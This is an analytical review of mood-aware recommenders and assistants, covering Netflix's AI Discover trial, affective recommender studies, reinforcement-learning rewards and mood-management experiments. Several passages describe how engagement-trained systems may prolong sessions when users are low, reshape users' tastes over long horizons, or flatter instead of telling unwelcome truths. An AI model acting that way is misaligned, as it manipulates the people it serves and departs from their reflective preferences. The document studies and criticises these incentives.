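# AI systems that choose content by the user's mood, and whether they change what people prefer

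## What it means to choose content by mood, and to change what someone prefers

A mood-aware system is a computer program that uses an estimate of a person's mood to choose what to show or say to them. It may be a recommender, which picks a few films, songs or posts from a large catalogue and ranks them for one user, or an assistant such as ChatGPT, which replies in conversation.

On 3 November 2026 Netflix began testing something close to this in its TV app. The AI Discover tab, open at first to a limited group of subscribers in the United States who watch in English, shows a set of themes, each with a preview clip from a series or film, and the viewer picks one. Some themes match how viewers want to feel ("Something Light", "Scare Me"), while others match their company ("Family Movie Night") or the time they have ("Quick Watches"), according to WebWire's *Netflix launches AI-powered discovery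 trial*. Picking a theme brings up a list of titles and then narrower themes, and a "Something Different" button replaces the list (Cobb, 2026, *Netflix Adds AI Recommendation Option to TV App*). Next to every title, a "Tune Your Recommendations" button lets the viewer keep the title as a recommendation or tell Netflix to drop it. Netflix asks viewers who drop a title whether they are not interested or have already seen it (송, 2026, *넷플릭스 AI 디스커버, 채팅창 없이 테마 고른다…유튜브 맞서 시청 ‘질’ 내세운다*). The tab has no text box, and members in the test cannot hide it.

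Netflix's publicity leaves unclear whether the viewer declares a mood or Netflix infers one. In its announcement, quoted in Moss (2026), *Netflix launches new AI discover option to find what to watch*, Netflix credits the feature to a new "intelligence layer" that "responds to what members tell us in real time". A spokesperson went further in a statement quoted in The A.V. Club's *Netflix's new AI wants to really, really know you* (2026), and spoke of understanding what subscribers "are in the mood for right now". The mechanism that reporters describe fits the more modest claim, because viewers declare a wish by choosing a theme. None of the reporters describes Netflix reading faces, voices or heart rates.

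Netflix does use inference, but earlier, when it composes the menu. 송 reports that Netflix generates the themes partly from what a member has recently watched, finished or liked, so two people who feel exactly the same may see different choices. Viewers also aren't quite declaring a mood when they pick a theme. "Scare Me" describes an effect that someone wants, while "Something Light" could appeal to someone who is exhausted, someone who is cheerful, or a parent with a small child in the room.

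In a trial search tool for iPhones and iPads, Netflix lets members who opt in describe what they want in their own words and refine the results by mood and taste, so they can state their mood directly. Netflix's main recommender, which arranges the homepage, works from behaviour. Netflix's help page lists its inputs as viewing history and ratings, the habits of members with similar tastes, facts about the titles, language, device, time of day, and how long the member watched. The list does not include mood, though the time of day and the device may well partly reflect it.

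### Mood, emotion and preference

In everyday speech, people use "mood", "emotion" and "feeling" almost interchangeably. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviews 207 papers on recommenders that take account of feelings, and classifies them using a scheme from the psychologist Klaus Scherer. The scheme separates states by how long they last, how intense they are and how closely they attach to a particular thing. An emotion is brief and about something, like the jolt of fear when a door slams in a horror film. A mood is milder, lasts for hours or longer and has no single object; someone can be irritable all evening about nothing in particular. Preferences belong to a third category, attitudes, which are fairly stable evaluations of things or people. Someone who likes horror films still likes them on evenings when they don't feel like watching one.

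Psychologists often describe a feeling on two scales, valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how activating it is). Contentment is pleasant and low in arousal, excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, and gloom is unpleasant and low in arousal. The same scales can describe content, so a clip of rain on a tent scores as pleasant and calming, and a car chase as exciting. A recommender can therefore describe viewers and videos in the same terms, however it estimates the viewer's mood.

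In a talk reported in Bloomberg's *Netflix Aims to Use AI to Help Viewers Manage Content Overload* (2026), Elizabeth Stone, Netflix's chief product and technology officer, said viewers ask "what's right for me, and what's right for me in this moment". The first question is about stable taste and the second about a passing state, and the answers can differ. Recommenders have always worked with stable taste because, as Hasan and Bunescu point out, any history of clicks, purchases or ratings contains some record of what a person likes. Fortune (2024) gives the example of a subscriber who has watched a lot of Hindi productions. Netflix could promote the American film *Heart of Stone* to that subscriber with clips of the Bollywood actress Alia Bhatt instead of its lead, Gal Gadot. Such a guess about taste may stay accurate for years, but a guess about mood can be outdated by the next morning.

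### Mood as input and mood as target

To get better at choosing, a system needs some measure of success. A common one is engagement, measured by clicks, watch time, reactions and return visits. Some engineers train recommenders and assistants by reinforcement learning. They turn success into a single number, called the reward, let the system try different choices, and adjust the system so that choices that bring more reward become more likely. Nobody has to specify why a choice works, so if the reward is minutes watched, training favours whatever increases watch time, regardless of the reason.

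Mood can enter such a system in two places. Suppose a nurse gets home tired and a little low and opens a video app, which correctly estimates her state.

When mood is an input, the system treats her tiredness as one more fact that helps predict what she will want, and gives her mood no value of its own. When they are tired, people with her tastes tend to finish a gentle baking programme and abandon a war film, so the system puts the baking programme at the top of the screen. But if she has been waiting all week for a harrowing documentary, and her history suggests that she would choose it even tonight, the system puts the documentary at the top.

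When the system targets mood, its reward depends on how the viewer feels. It might judge this by whether she taps a smiling face at the end of the session, or sounds calmer when she next speaks to the remote control. The system would probably choose the baking programme again. It would now reject the documentary, even though she would have picked it, because it would leave her sadder at midnight than she was at ten.

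So the two apps might show her the same screens on most nights, and differ only when what she wants isn't what would cheer her up. The app's aim is separate from the viewer's own motives, though the two are easy to confuse. People choose media to change how they feel, which is the central claim of mood management theory, and Hasan and Bunescu mention viewers who pick upbeat films for a boost. An app that predicts such a choice is still using mood as an input. Mood becomes the target only when the system is trained or tuned to produce an emotional response.

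By that standard AI Discover, as Netflix has described it, belongs on the input side. The themes help to predict a choice, and the result that matters commercially is engagement. Slashdot's *Netflix Launches First AI-Branded Content Recommendations Feature on TVs* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Variety reports the hope that the feature will increase total watch time. Netflix calls AI Discover a "test kitchen", and Keys (2026), in *Netflix tests AI-powered content discovery on smart TVs*, notes that Netflix will use engagement and subscriber feedback to help decide which experiments to keep. The company's account of its main recommender shifts from estimating how likely a member is to enjoy a title to improving its prediction of what the member is "most likely to watch". Watching and enjoyment usually go together, but a tired person can watch three hours and enjoy only one of them.

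The same issue arises when an assistant writes replies. If the nurse types that her shift was dreadful, the assistant can use that to keep its answer short and save a detailed plan for later. But if its developers trained it on how much better users feel after a reply, it will tend to comfort her rather than make an unwelcome remark about how many double shifts she has agreed to this month.

Whether an app uses mood as an input or a target doesn't determine whether it is harmless or manipulative. An app that uses mood only as an input, with minutes watched as its reward, may learn that a user watches longest when she is low, and then show her whatever prolongs the session. An app that uses mood as a target may be doing what she asked, if she set it to help her wind down by eleven. Whether an app has an incentive to change her tastes also depends on its horizon, the number of future steps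 it counts when it values an action. If it counts only tonight's reward, changing her tastes doesn't increase that value, though the app may still change them by accident. If it counts the next three months, any change that makes her easier to please later raises the value of the actions that cause it.

### Four explanations for the same viewing record

Suppose the app offers the nurse soothing clips every night for two months, and their share of her viewing rises from a tenth to a half. What explains the increase?

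Perhaps the app satisfied a preference she already had. She always liked something gentle after a hard shift, and she used to look for it herself before the app made it easy to find.

Alternatively, she may just have had a bad two months. The ward was short of staff, she came home low most nights, and she goes back to thrillers when the rota eases. Her choices changed because her mood did, but she followed the same rule throughout, choosing gentle things when tired and thrillers when rested.

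One of the clips may also have shown a man restoring old clocks. She had never seen this before, liked it immediately, and would have liked it a year earlier if anyone had shown it to her. This is preference discovery, because she has learned of a taste she already had.

The other possibility is that her preferences have changed. On her days off, when she is rested and in good spirits, she now picks soothing clips where she once picked thrillers, which have come to feel like hard work. The change persists after the app stops pushing the clips, and it would not have happened if the app had shown her a mixture over those two months. This is a preference shift, a lasting change in what a person would choose that is caused by the system's choices.

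While the app keeps showing her the clips, her viewing record can look the same in all four cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what she picks when rested, what she picks after a period without the clips, and what she would have picked if the app had shown her something else. Researchers can't observe the last of these for any one person, because each person lives through the two months only once. They can only approximate it by comparing groups of people who saw different things.

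The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. Clock restoration appealed immediately, but many tastes take practice, and it is hard to say whether a person who comes to enjoy opera on the tenth attempt already had the taste or developed it. The categories are harder to apply when the app affects mood itself. If the clips keep the nurse up until one in the morning, she will be more tired the next day and will want more soothing clips that night. Her rule has not changed, but the app has changed her choices by changing how often she is tired.

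A passing mood may also have a lasting effect on what a system recommends. Netflix's main recommender gives more weight to titles a member has engaged with recently than to older ones. In a similar system, the nurse's two gloomy months would count for more than her years of watching thrillers, and she might still be offered soothing clips after her mood had lifted. The weighting rule alone does not show whether her tastes would then change to match the recommendations, which would have to be tested by experiment.

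### When a change is welcome

A preference shift is not necessarily bad. Friends, teachers and librarians shift people's tastes all the time, and people thank them for it. The welcome shifts differ from the others in how the person views the change, and describing that view requires two more terms.

A reflective preference is one a person endorses when they are informed, calm and have time to think. The nurse may meet none of these conditions at midnight on a Tuesday. A reflective preference need not be high-minded, since she may think it over on a Sunday morning and decide that soothing clips are exactly what she wants in the evenings. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, she may wish that she wanted less late-night video, or that she still had the patience for long novels. If so, an app that gradually weaned her off the clips would serve her by changing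 her preferences. An app that satisfied every midnight choice could fail her even if it left her preferences unchanged.

Asking the nurse whether a change in her tastes was good is unreliable, because her answer may depend on when she is asked. After the change, she may approve of her new tastes because she now has them, so her approval is weak evidence that the change was good. Beforehand, she may reject the change out of ignorance, as people do with food they have never tried. Her agreement probably deserves the most weight if she gave it beforehand, knowing what the system would try to do, and still stands by it after some time away from the system.

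The button in AI Discover lets viewers keep or drop one title at a time. They cannot use it to ask for fewer cliffhangers after 11 p.m. or for help getting back to longer films. Netflix has promised more ways to adjust the recommendations.

The question is whether systems that choose content by mood serve the preferences people hold on reflection or change those preferences without their consent, and how anyone could tell which they do. The evidence comes from developers' tests of their own systems, laboratory experiments on mood and media choice, records of everyday media use, formal models, training experiments with simulated users, randomised trials on live feeds, studies of conversational assistants, and documents from companies, courts and regulators.

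## How mood-aware recommenders work and what their builders test

Most mood-aware recommenders are ordinary recommenders with an extra stage. In the general design that Hasan and Bunescu draw from the literature, one component estimates how the user feels, and another uses each item's text, sound or images to label the feeling it conveys. A conventional recommender uses the user's past behaviour to pick candidates, and the system then moves those that suit the estimated mood up the list, so mood mostly affects the order of items the user would probably like anyway. The system records what the user does next, such as playing a song to the end or closing a window, and may adjust its estimates.

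### Estimating the mood

Developers can ask users what mood they are in. The music service Deezer lets listeners choose among six moods, and Hasan and Bunescu describe a recipe recommender in which cooks set their mood with sliders. Developers can also infer mood from behavior and bodily signals. Researchers have tried typing rhythm, mouse movement, social media posts, facial expression, voice, skin conductance and brain activity.

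*EE-Motion* (Roccotelli, Aghilar and colleagues, 2026) describes a music website that converts the brain's electrical activity, read by a consumer headband, into positions on the valence and arousal scales. For valence, the site takes the logarithm of the ratio of alpha-wave power (8 to 13 cycles a second) on the right side of the forehead to that on the left. For arousal, it divides the power of the faster beta waves by the power of the alpha waves. A fixed formula then scales both numbers to between 0 and 1, and the site updates them eight times a second.

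Roccotelli and colleagues call these numbers proxies rather than validated emotion recognition. They tested how fast the site responds and whether it ranks songs as well live as offline, but not whether a listener it rates as "calm and pleasant" feels that way. Visitors without a headband can drag a cursor across the same two scales, and the recommender treats those coordinates the same way as the headband's. Any error in the headband's estimate can therefore affect which songs it recommends.

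Developers often report high accuracy for mood inference, but the figures depend heavily on what they count as the right answer. For *Can e-Commerce Recommender Systems be More Popular with Online Shoppers* (2016), Shi and Marini worked with a French shopping site to sort its customers into stressed and relaxed. They measured how long people held down a key, how long they stayed on a page, how often they clicked, and how far they moved the mouse each time. Their tool correctly classified 83% of the 53 people they built it on and 87% of another 47. Always guessing the more common mood would have scored about 57% in either group.

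To produce the two moods, Shi and Marini showed one group a relaxing video and gave them unlimited time to choose a camera for a friend. The other group watched a stressful video, then had 15 minutes, with a countdown clock, to choose a photocopier and write a formal case for it to a supervisor. People who are short of time probably click faster and leave pages sooner whether or not they feel stressed, so the tool may partly detect hurry.

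At the same accuracy, the tool's "stressed" label is also less reliable on a live site, where fewer people are stressed. The tool labelled about 27% of live shoppers as stressed. If it was right 85% of the time for both moods, only about 17% of shoppers were really stressed, and nearly half of those it labelled stressed were relaxed.

*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 98.3%, but its users were simulated and had no feelings to check the predictions against. The researchers grouped the users' daily activity into clusters and labelled each one. For example, they labelled heavy scrolling with little watching "stressed" and a burst of likes and shares "excited". They then trained a model to predict these labels from much the same activity. The model recovered their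 labelling rule almost perfectly, but that isn't evidence about whether a real person who scrolls a lot is stressed.

*EmoHeal* (2025) picks therapeutic music to suit the emotions users describe. In its test, participants judged the system's accuracy themselves. About 85% agreed that it had recognised their emotion, and 87.5% agreed that their mood had improved. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.72, which the developers treat as validating their approach. But participants who enjoyed the session might well have rated both highly, however accurate the system was.

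Better software won't remove some limits, because they come from the signal. A listener may skip a song because it doesn't suit their mood or because they dislike it. A brain reading that changes eight times a second reflects momentary reactions more than mood. Hasan and Bunescu criticize researchers for confusing mood with emotion, and their table of mood-aware systems has seven entries, compared with about fifty for emotion. The distinction can affect predictions. They describe a fashion study by Piazza and colleagues in which questionnaire measures of mood improved predictions of how 337 participants would rate clothes, especially for new users, while measures of passing emotion added noise.

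### Matching music to a declared mood

In *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input*, Zeng (2025) let listeners pick a mood from a list instead of inferring it. Zeng's website takes a listener's most-played Spotify tracks, finds similar ones, and looks up the valence and energy of each, using energy as a proxy for arousal. On scales from 0 to 1, Jason Mraz's "I'm Yours" has a valence of 0.71 and an energy of 0.44, while Linkin Park's "Numb" has a valence of 0.21 and an energy of 0.87.

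The site then measures the straight-line distance D between each song and the chosen mood, and gives the song a weight of exp(−D/k). Songs near the mood are more likely to come up, but the selection is still partly random, so the same mood doesn't always bring the same songs. k controls how much the mood matters. For a calm, pleasant mood at valence 0.7 and energy 0.3, setting k to 0.2 makes "I'm Yours" about 21 times as likely as "Numb". With k at 5, the value in one of Zeng's illustrations, it is only 1.13 times as likely. Two such systems could therefore respond to the same declared mood differently, with one filtering songs strongly and the other hardly at all.

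Six participants rated pairs of recommendations from 1 to 5, without knowing which of the two took account of their mood. The mood-assisted songs averaged 3.59 and the others 2.67, over 27 ratings each. The filter seems to have worked partly by preventing bad choices, since the mood-assisted songs received only 4 ratings of 1 or 2, compared with 13 for the others. Zeng calculates that the probability of such a difference arising by chance is about 0.01. That calculation treats all 54 ratings as independent although they came from six people, so the evidence is weaker than the 0.01 figure implies.

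| Mood chosen | Average rating without mood | Average rating with mood | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 2.33 | 5.00 | 2.67 |
| Sad | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Tired | 2.33 | 3.67 | 1.33 |
| Angry | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Excited | 2.00 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Neutral | 3.33 | 3.67 | 0.33 |
| Happy | 3.67 | 4.00 | 0.33 |
| Distressed | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.00 |
| Stimulated | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.00 |

"Relaxed" gained the most. "Stimulated" gained nothing, partly because listeners who chose it already rated the ordinary recommendations 4.67 out of 5, which left almost no room to improve. Zeng doesn't explain why that rating started so high. If the ordinary recommendations were lively because they resembled participants' lively favourites, "excited", another high-energy mood, should also have started high, but it started at 2.00. The averages are consistent with three ratings per mood, so one badly chosen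 song could account for much of the difference between moods.

It is also unclear whether listeners were declaring the mood they wanted or the mood they were in, because Zeng describes the choice both ways. Someone who picks "sad" may be sad and want songs to match, or may be cheerful and want sad songs. The higher ratings show that people liked getting songs that matched the word they chose, but not whether the songs left anyone feeling better, which a system that targets mood would need to measure.

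### Queueing music for a predicted mood

MeloTune, an iPhone app, tries to get ahead of the listener. Xu (2026), in *MeloTune*, argues that a skip comes too late to be useful, because by then the mood has already moved on. The app therefore estimates both the listener's current mood and how fast it is changing, and chooses music for the mood it expects in five minutes:

predicted mood = current mood + (5 minutes × rate of change) + adjustment for intent

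If a listener's energy is 55 on the app's scale of 0 to 99 and is falling by 4 points a minute, the app sets a target of 35. It lowers the target by another 15 points if it infers that the listener wants to calm down. Every five minutes it compares the new target with the one it used for the current queue. If the two differ by more than 15 points on either scale, and the app's confidence is high enough, it replaces the queue.

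The first two terms of the formula use mood as an input, but the adjustment for intent moves the music beyond the predicted mood, towards a goal. The listener may want this, but the app has to infer the goal from behaviour. In tests on stored sessions, it identified the intent correctly 69.4% of the time.

Xu trained the network on 204 of Xu's own listening sessions. On sessions held back from training, its estimates were off by an average of 11.9 points for valence and 18.2 for energy. The average error for energy is larger than the 15-point change that triggers a new queue, so the app will sometimes change the music because of these errors, unless they tend to run in the same direction.

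MeloTune also accounts for the same song exciting some listeners but not others. It starts from a standard arousal score for each track and adjusts it by genre and time of day, using skips, completed plays and volume changes. In one listener's session, 22 observations of pop in the afternoon lowered the app's arousal estimate for such music by 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1. Skips are ambiguous here too, so the app may change its arousal estimate when a skip only reflects the listener's taste.

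Xu has not yet reported a controlled trial. The evidence so far includes an observation that, on typical evenings, the app often predicts a fall in arousal and the listener confirms it on the mood dial several minutes later. But the app queues calmer music in the meantime, and the listener's log would look the same whether arousal would have fallen anyway or the music lowered it.

A similar loop became visible when Xu linked two phones so that their owners could share a mood. Each phone changed its music in response to the other, treated the new music as a sign of its own listener's mood, and sent that mood back. Xu fixed this with a 60-second delay, during which music triggered by the other phone doesn't count towards the listener's mood. After that, the app treats continued listening as implicit consent and counts the music.

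### Rewarding recovery from a bad mood

Jain and colleagues go further and build a better mood into the reward. On most days their system shows each simulated user the video with the highest predicted engagement. When negative or neutral feelings have dominated for three or more days in a row, a reinforcement learning program takes over. Its reward for showing video a to a user in state s is:

R(s, a) = R_eng(s, a) + α · R_emo(s, a) + β · R_cause(s, a)

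The first term, R_eng, measures engagement, such as watch time and scrolling, scaled so that very long sessions don't inflate it. R_emo, the recovery bonus, is 1 when the user moves from a negative state to a neutral or positive one, and 0 otherwise. R_cause rewards improvements in features that a statistical search identified as causes of the next day's emotion, each with its own weight. The numbers α and β set how much the second and third terms count. Jain and colleagues set β to 0.5. They also use α for the program's learning rate and list a value only for that, so it is unclear how much recovery counts relative to engagement.

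The bonus applies each time a user leaves a bad state, so it applies three times for a user who sinks and recovers three times in a month and never for one who stays content. The program discounts each future day by 5%, so a reward two weeks away still counts for about half. In principle, such a program could gain more reward when users relapse. That didn't happen in the simulation, where the share of users who swung repeatedly between intense positive and negative states fell from 57.5% to 0.4%.

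A more serious problem is that the simulation defines emotions as patterns of engagement. "Disappointed" means passive use with little engagement, and "happy" means frequent interaction and steady viewing. A user who "recovers" from one to the other has, by definition, started using the app more. The recovery bonus is therefore partly a second reward for engagement, and the simulation can't test the trade-off between keeping someone watching and leaving them better off, which is what makes a mood target interesting. The causal term doesn't help much, since the search ranked watch time as a leading cause of both a happy next day and a stressed one.

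Compared with a system that only predicts engagement, the combined system cut the average number of negative days over a simulated month from 5.22 to 2.14, while engagement fell by only 2.25%. But when Jain and colleagues kept the learning program and removed only the recovery bonus, negative days rose only from 14.98 to 15.45, and recovery was slightly faster (7.74 days against 7.82 with the bonus). Most of the combined system's reduction in negative days presumably comes from switching programs after three bad days, and little from rewarding recovery. Developers of assistants have tried related rewards, including simulated users' emotion scores and, at Meta, heart reactions.

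### Choosing the moment and the tone

An estimate of mood can also help a company decide when to make an offer. Shi and Marini tested this on the French shopping site for two weeks, randomly dividing 52,896 users into three equal groups. One group saw recommendations as usual. The second saw them only when the tool classified the user as stressed, and the third only when it classified the user as relaxed.

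Apparently stressed users clicked on 0.82% of the recommendations they saw, compared with 1.60% for the ordinary group and 1.95% for apparently relaxed users. Apparently stressed users also closed recommendations slightly more often, and did so faster. Shi and Marini conclude that stress makes people less receptive. But the experiment randomised when the site showed users recommendations, not their moods. Someone labelled "stressed" may have been a brisk shopper who knew what they wanted, and calming them down might not have made them click.

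The group that saw recommendations only when relaxed received 27% fewer of them than the ordinary group and clicked 11% fewer times in total. A shop might accept that loss to avoid annoying its customers, but if it wanted as many clicks as possible, it would keep interrupting everyone.

Timing offers this way could be considerate to shoppers, and a relaxed person may be better able to judge an offer. But the technique finds the mood in which people accept most often, whether or not they judge well in it, and for comfort food or a late-night loan that mood might be stress. The study counted clicks and didn't measure whether shoppers were later glad of what they had clicked on. Shi and Marini also suggest that shops could relax their customers first, for example by changing the colours of the page, which would mean altering mood as well as detecting it.

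Language models can change the item itself. *Hope, Fear, or Anger?*, by Eknes-Riple, Jeng and colleagues, reports a 2025 experiment with 150 Americans. The researchers asked participants whether they felt hopeful, fearful or angry, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite opinion articles in each of those tones. Participants then chose a favourite from articles on their most and least preferred topics. When an article was on the least preferred topic, matching its tone to the reader's feeling multiplied its odds of being chosen by 3.8. Across all the articles, topic still mattered more than tone. A preferred topic multiplied the odds by 3.8, and a matching tone by 1.6.

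Matching tone might broaden what people read, as Eknes-Riple and colleagues hope, but their results also show that a system can change someone's choice without any sign that their tastes have changed. A reader who dislikes immigration coverage and picks an angry article about it while angry may dislike the subject just as much the next day, but a recommender that learns from the choice would record an interest in immigration. If such a system rewrote articles to win clicks, it might avoid hopeful versions, which had 26% lower odds of a click than the others, while fearful versions had 44% higher odds.

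### What the tests leave out

These studies all measure how well a recommendation suits the moment, or how well a program predicts a label. Researchers would have to follow people for weeks to detect a shift in preferences. Zeng's participants judged single recommendations, and the news experiment lasted one session. The shopping trial ran for two weeks, but it compared responses to individual offers and did not check whether anyone's interests had changed by the end.

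Jain and colleagues simulate a whole month, but they redraw each user's preferences among four kinds of video every day, from a distribution that depends only on whether the user is casual, engaged or highly active. Recommendations can't alter that distribution, so the test would find no shift in preferences whatever the system recommended.

It is hard to say how typical this is. Hasan and Bunescu sort their 207 papers by features such as data source, technique and the emotional terms they use, but they don't count how many followed users over time, and some may have. Although they write that moods shape long-term patterns of consumption, they don't list long-term evaluation as an open problem. The problems they list are combining different kinds of feeling in one model, building larger datasets, using terms more precisely and drawing on several signals at once.

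Xu's planned trial of MeloTune would compare the app with a version that queues music for the listener's current mood, in about 200 sessions with about ten listeners. It would measure prediction accuracy, skips, session length and satisfaction. If the app gradually led a listener to prefer calm music and then played plenty of it, that listener would probably skip less and stay longer, and the trial would record an improvement.

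## Laboratory experiments on mood and media choice

A developer who uses mood as an input needs a rule that links how people feel to what they choose. Communication researchers have been testing one such rule since about 1980. They put people in a mood, offer them television programmes, songs, news stories or games, and record what they pick.

The rule comes from mood management theory, which Dolf Zillmann published in 1988. Zillmann's basic thesis, as *Balancing media selections over time* quotes it, is that media can alter a mood and that choosing particular media "often serves the regulation of mood states". Gong, Huskey and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally modeling mood management theory*, divide the theory into four predictions. For a nurse who comes home low after a bad shift, they would be:

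- She will prefer pleasant programmes to grim ones.
- She will pick something that brings her arousal back to a moderate level, so something calm if the shift left her wound up and something exciting if it was long and empty.
- She will prefer whatever absorbs her most, because it interrupts her brooding.
- She will avoid hospital dramas and anything else that recalls the cause of her mood.

These predictions can conflict. A thriller may absorb her completely but is neither pleasant nor calming, and the theory has no formula for weighing these considerations.

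The theory also explains where such preferences come from. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mood Effects and Media Exposure*, people in a bad mood at first sample content more or less at random. When something brings relief, they remember it and look for it the next time they feel bad. With enough repetition, they can develop a lasting preference for that kind of content in that kind of mood without noticing. This closely resembles reinforcement learning, with the viewer as the learner and relief as the reward. If Zillmann is right, an app that chooses what people see when they feel bad also helps shape what they will want next time. However, the experiments mostly test what people choose and assume that the learning occurs.

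### Television after boredom or stress

In 1984 Jennings Bryant and Zillmann tested the prediction about arousal. They made students either bored or stressed and then let each one watch television in private. The students didn't know that the experimenters had rated every programme in advance as exciting or calming and were timing how long each student watched. Bowman and Tamborini (2012), in *Task demand and mood repair*, list football highlights, an action-adventure show and a game show among the exciting programmes, and a travel documentary, an orchestral concert and a nature programme among the calming ones.

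Bored students preferred the exciting programmes, as predicted. Later researchers disagree about what the stressed students did. Bowman and Tamborini report that they chose calming programmes, and so does *Mood Effects and Media Exposure*. But Gong and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against the theory, saying that stressed and relaxed viewers chose equally exciting programmes. A recommender should offer stressed people something calm if the first account is right, but knowing that they are stressed doesn't help if the second is.

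An even earlier experiment found evidence against the prediction about pleasant content. Zillmann, Hezel and Medoff (1980), in *The Effect of Affective States on Selective Exposure to Televised Entertainment Fare*, put people in a bad, neutral or good mood, then left them with a television during what appeared to be a waiting period. They could watch a situation comedy, a game show or an action drama, or leave the set off. People in a bad mood watched less of the comedy, the obvious choice for cheering up, than people in a neutral mood, and they avoided it throughout the ten-minute test.

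The fourth prediction may explain this result. Bowman and Tamborini say that the experimenters had provoked the participants, and that the comedies the participants avoided relied on hostile humour. Someone who has just been insulted may not want to watch a character insult someone else. A follow-up, *Selective Exposure To Televised Comedy Programs* (1982), set out to test the narrower prediction that annoyed people avoid comedy full of insult and ridicule. If this explanation is right, a recommender that labels content only by valence and arousal would make the same mistake as the simple prediction, because it would label an insult comedy as pleasant and recommend it to annoyed people, who are likely to avoid it.

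### Music while waiting for a task

Music suits these experiments because people can switch songs every few seconds. In 2002 Silvia Knobloch and Zillmann gave people in good and bad moods a digital jukebox. Those in a bad mood chose more happy music than sad, as the theory predicts. But Schramm and Wirth (2008), in *A case for an integrative view on affect regulation through media usage*, point out that those in a good mood chose more sad music than happy, although the theory predicts that people will prolong a good mood.

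In *Mood Adjustment via Mass Communication* (2003), Knobloch proposed that people often adjust their mood to suit what they have to do next, even if the new mood is less pleasant. For example, someone about to sit a difficult exam would feel better if they forgot about it, but they would probably do worse.

To test this, Knobloch had 64 students match ten pairs of cards on a computer. Some played a "game" with cartoon characters and triumphant brass, while others performed a "task" with grey symbols and monotonous sounds. The cards stayed face up for one second, which made the activity lively, or eight seconds, which made it tedious. The computer then told the students that it was analysing their mouse movements and that they would soon match cards for about another 15 minutes. While they waited, they had seven minutes to listen to any of eight recent hits. Four were upbeat, such as 'N Sync's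 "Bye Bye Bye", and four were slow and sad, such as Whitney Houston's "I Learned From the Best".

Over the whole seven minutes, the groups didn't differ significantly in how much upbeat music they heard, so the basic theory's prediction failed. But in the first minute, the task group listened to upbeat songs for 43 seconds, compared with 27 for the game group. The task group spent about two thirds of the first three minutes on upbeat songs, but only a third of the next three. In the last minute, they divided their time equally between upbeat and other songs. The game group divided their time fairly evenly throughout. Knobloch concludes that the task group first cheered themselves up and then settled down to concentrate.

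That reading is plausible, but the design can't establish it. The same card-matching exercise set both the students' mood and their expectations, so the students who felt worse also expected more dull work. Only the timing separates the two influences. Knobloch also didn't predict the late return to upbeat music among students facing the tedious version of the task, and explained it afterwards as wavering between concentration and distraction. Running out of good songs is a less likely explanation, because 61% of the students had listened to four songs or fewer.

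If Knobloch is right, a music app would need information about the listener's plans as well as their mood. MeloTune forecasts how a listener will feel in five minutes, but the forecast would miss the change unless the app also had data on upcoming tasks.

### Staying angry and choosing sadness

In *Mood Adjustment to Social Situations Through Mass Media Use*, Knobloch-Westerwick and Alter (2006) studied anger. They gave 86 students a bogus test of how well they could read emotions in faces. The students then received a message, apparently from the supervisor, that called their results poor or, in the harsher version, worthless. Half the students knew they would later evaluate the supervisor, which gave them a chance to retaliate. All the students then spent four minutes browsing an online magazine with six positive and six negative news stories. The table gives their average reading times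 over the last two minutes.

| Group | Positive news (seconds) | Negative news (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Women, no chance to retaliate | 42 | 39 |
| Women, chance to retaliate | 51 | 31 |
| Men, no chance to retaliate | 62 | 21 |
| Men, chance to retaliate | 32 | 44 |

Men who couldn't retaliate read mostly good news, as mood management theory predicts. Men who could retaliate read mostly bad news, while women who could retaliate read more good news than women who couldn't. Knobloch-Westerwick and Alter infer that the men were keeping themselves angry until they could retaliate, and that the women were trying to calm down, because people disapprove more of aggression in women.

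Knobloch-Westerwick and Alter inferred these motives from the reading times, and other results fit their explanation less well. The harsher message made no detectable difference, although the experiment was too small to detect a minor one. Students who read more good news gave the supervisor slightly better ratings (a correlation of 0.22). The researchers suggest that the news softened the students, but forgiving people may simply prefer cheerful news. The difference between men and women may be specific to this kind of insult and to American students of the time. Still, a system that detected only these people's anger could not have predicted who wanted which stories.

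Sadness produces similar exceptions. *Mood Effects and Media Exposure* describes an experiment in which people who had lost a lover preferred sad love songs to happy ones. In another, lonely older people preferred documentaries about unhappy people their own age, while contented ones preferred documentaries about happy people. The sad songs may have helped listeners feel less alone, and the documentaries may have given lonely viewers advice.

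Mary Beth Oliver, who studied why people enjoy sad films, drew attention to how viewers feel about their own sadness. As Schramm and Wirth explain, two viewers may be equally sad during a drama, but one finds the feeling acceptable and keeps watching while the other changes the channel. An estimate of mood would be the same for both. The difference between them is closer to a meta-preference, a view about which feelings they want to have.

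Researchers distinguish "hedonic" entertainment, which people choose for pleasure, from "eudaimonic" entertainment, which they value for its meaning. In *Mood Repair Following Eudaimonic Media Selection* (2025), an experiment with 178 people, participants in both good and bad moods chose hedonic videos more often than eudaimonic ones. Both kinds improved mood to a similar extent, and the eudaimonic videos did so partly through elevation, the feeling of being moved by someone's goodness. A recommender that learned from these choices would mostly show hedonic videos. One designed to improve mood would have little basis for favoring either kind, and neither system would measure which videos people were glad to have watched.

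Zillmann responded to such exceptions by extending the theory's time frame. He argued that angry men put up with their anger now because revenge will feel good later, so they are still pursuing pleasure. Schramm and Wirth, following the psychologists Gerald Clore and Michael Robinson, object that almost any choice can count as seeking eventual pleasure, which makes the theory impossible to refute. Knobloch makes a similar complaint. Designers can't use the extended version because it no longer predicts what a sad person will want tonight.

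### Games that people choose and games that help

Bowman and Tamborini tested the prediction about absorbing content with a flight simulator. They bored some of their 172 students by having them thread metal washers onto a string for 20 minutes. The others spent 20 minutes on logic puzzles that were too hard for them, with 45 to 90 seconds for each puzzle and an experimenter urging them to do better. The students then spent two or three minutes with the simulator. Some flew the plane themselves, some shared control with an autopilot and some only watched. A fourth group watched while memorising information, to separate the effects of mental effort from those of physical control. More control improved people's moods up to a point, beyond which the game helped less.

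In a later experiment, Bowman and Tamborini (2015, *In the Mood to Game*) let people choose a game's difficulty. Most preferred a moderately demanding game, and stressed people preferred it more strongly than bored people did. But mood improved most among stressed people who chose the moderate game and bored people who chose the hard one.

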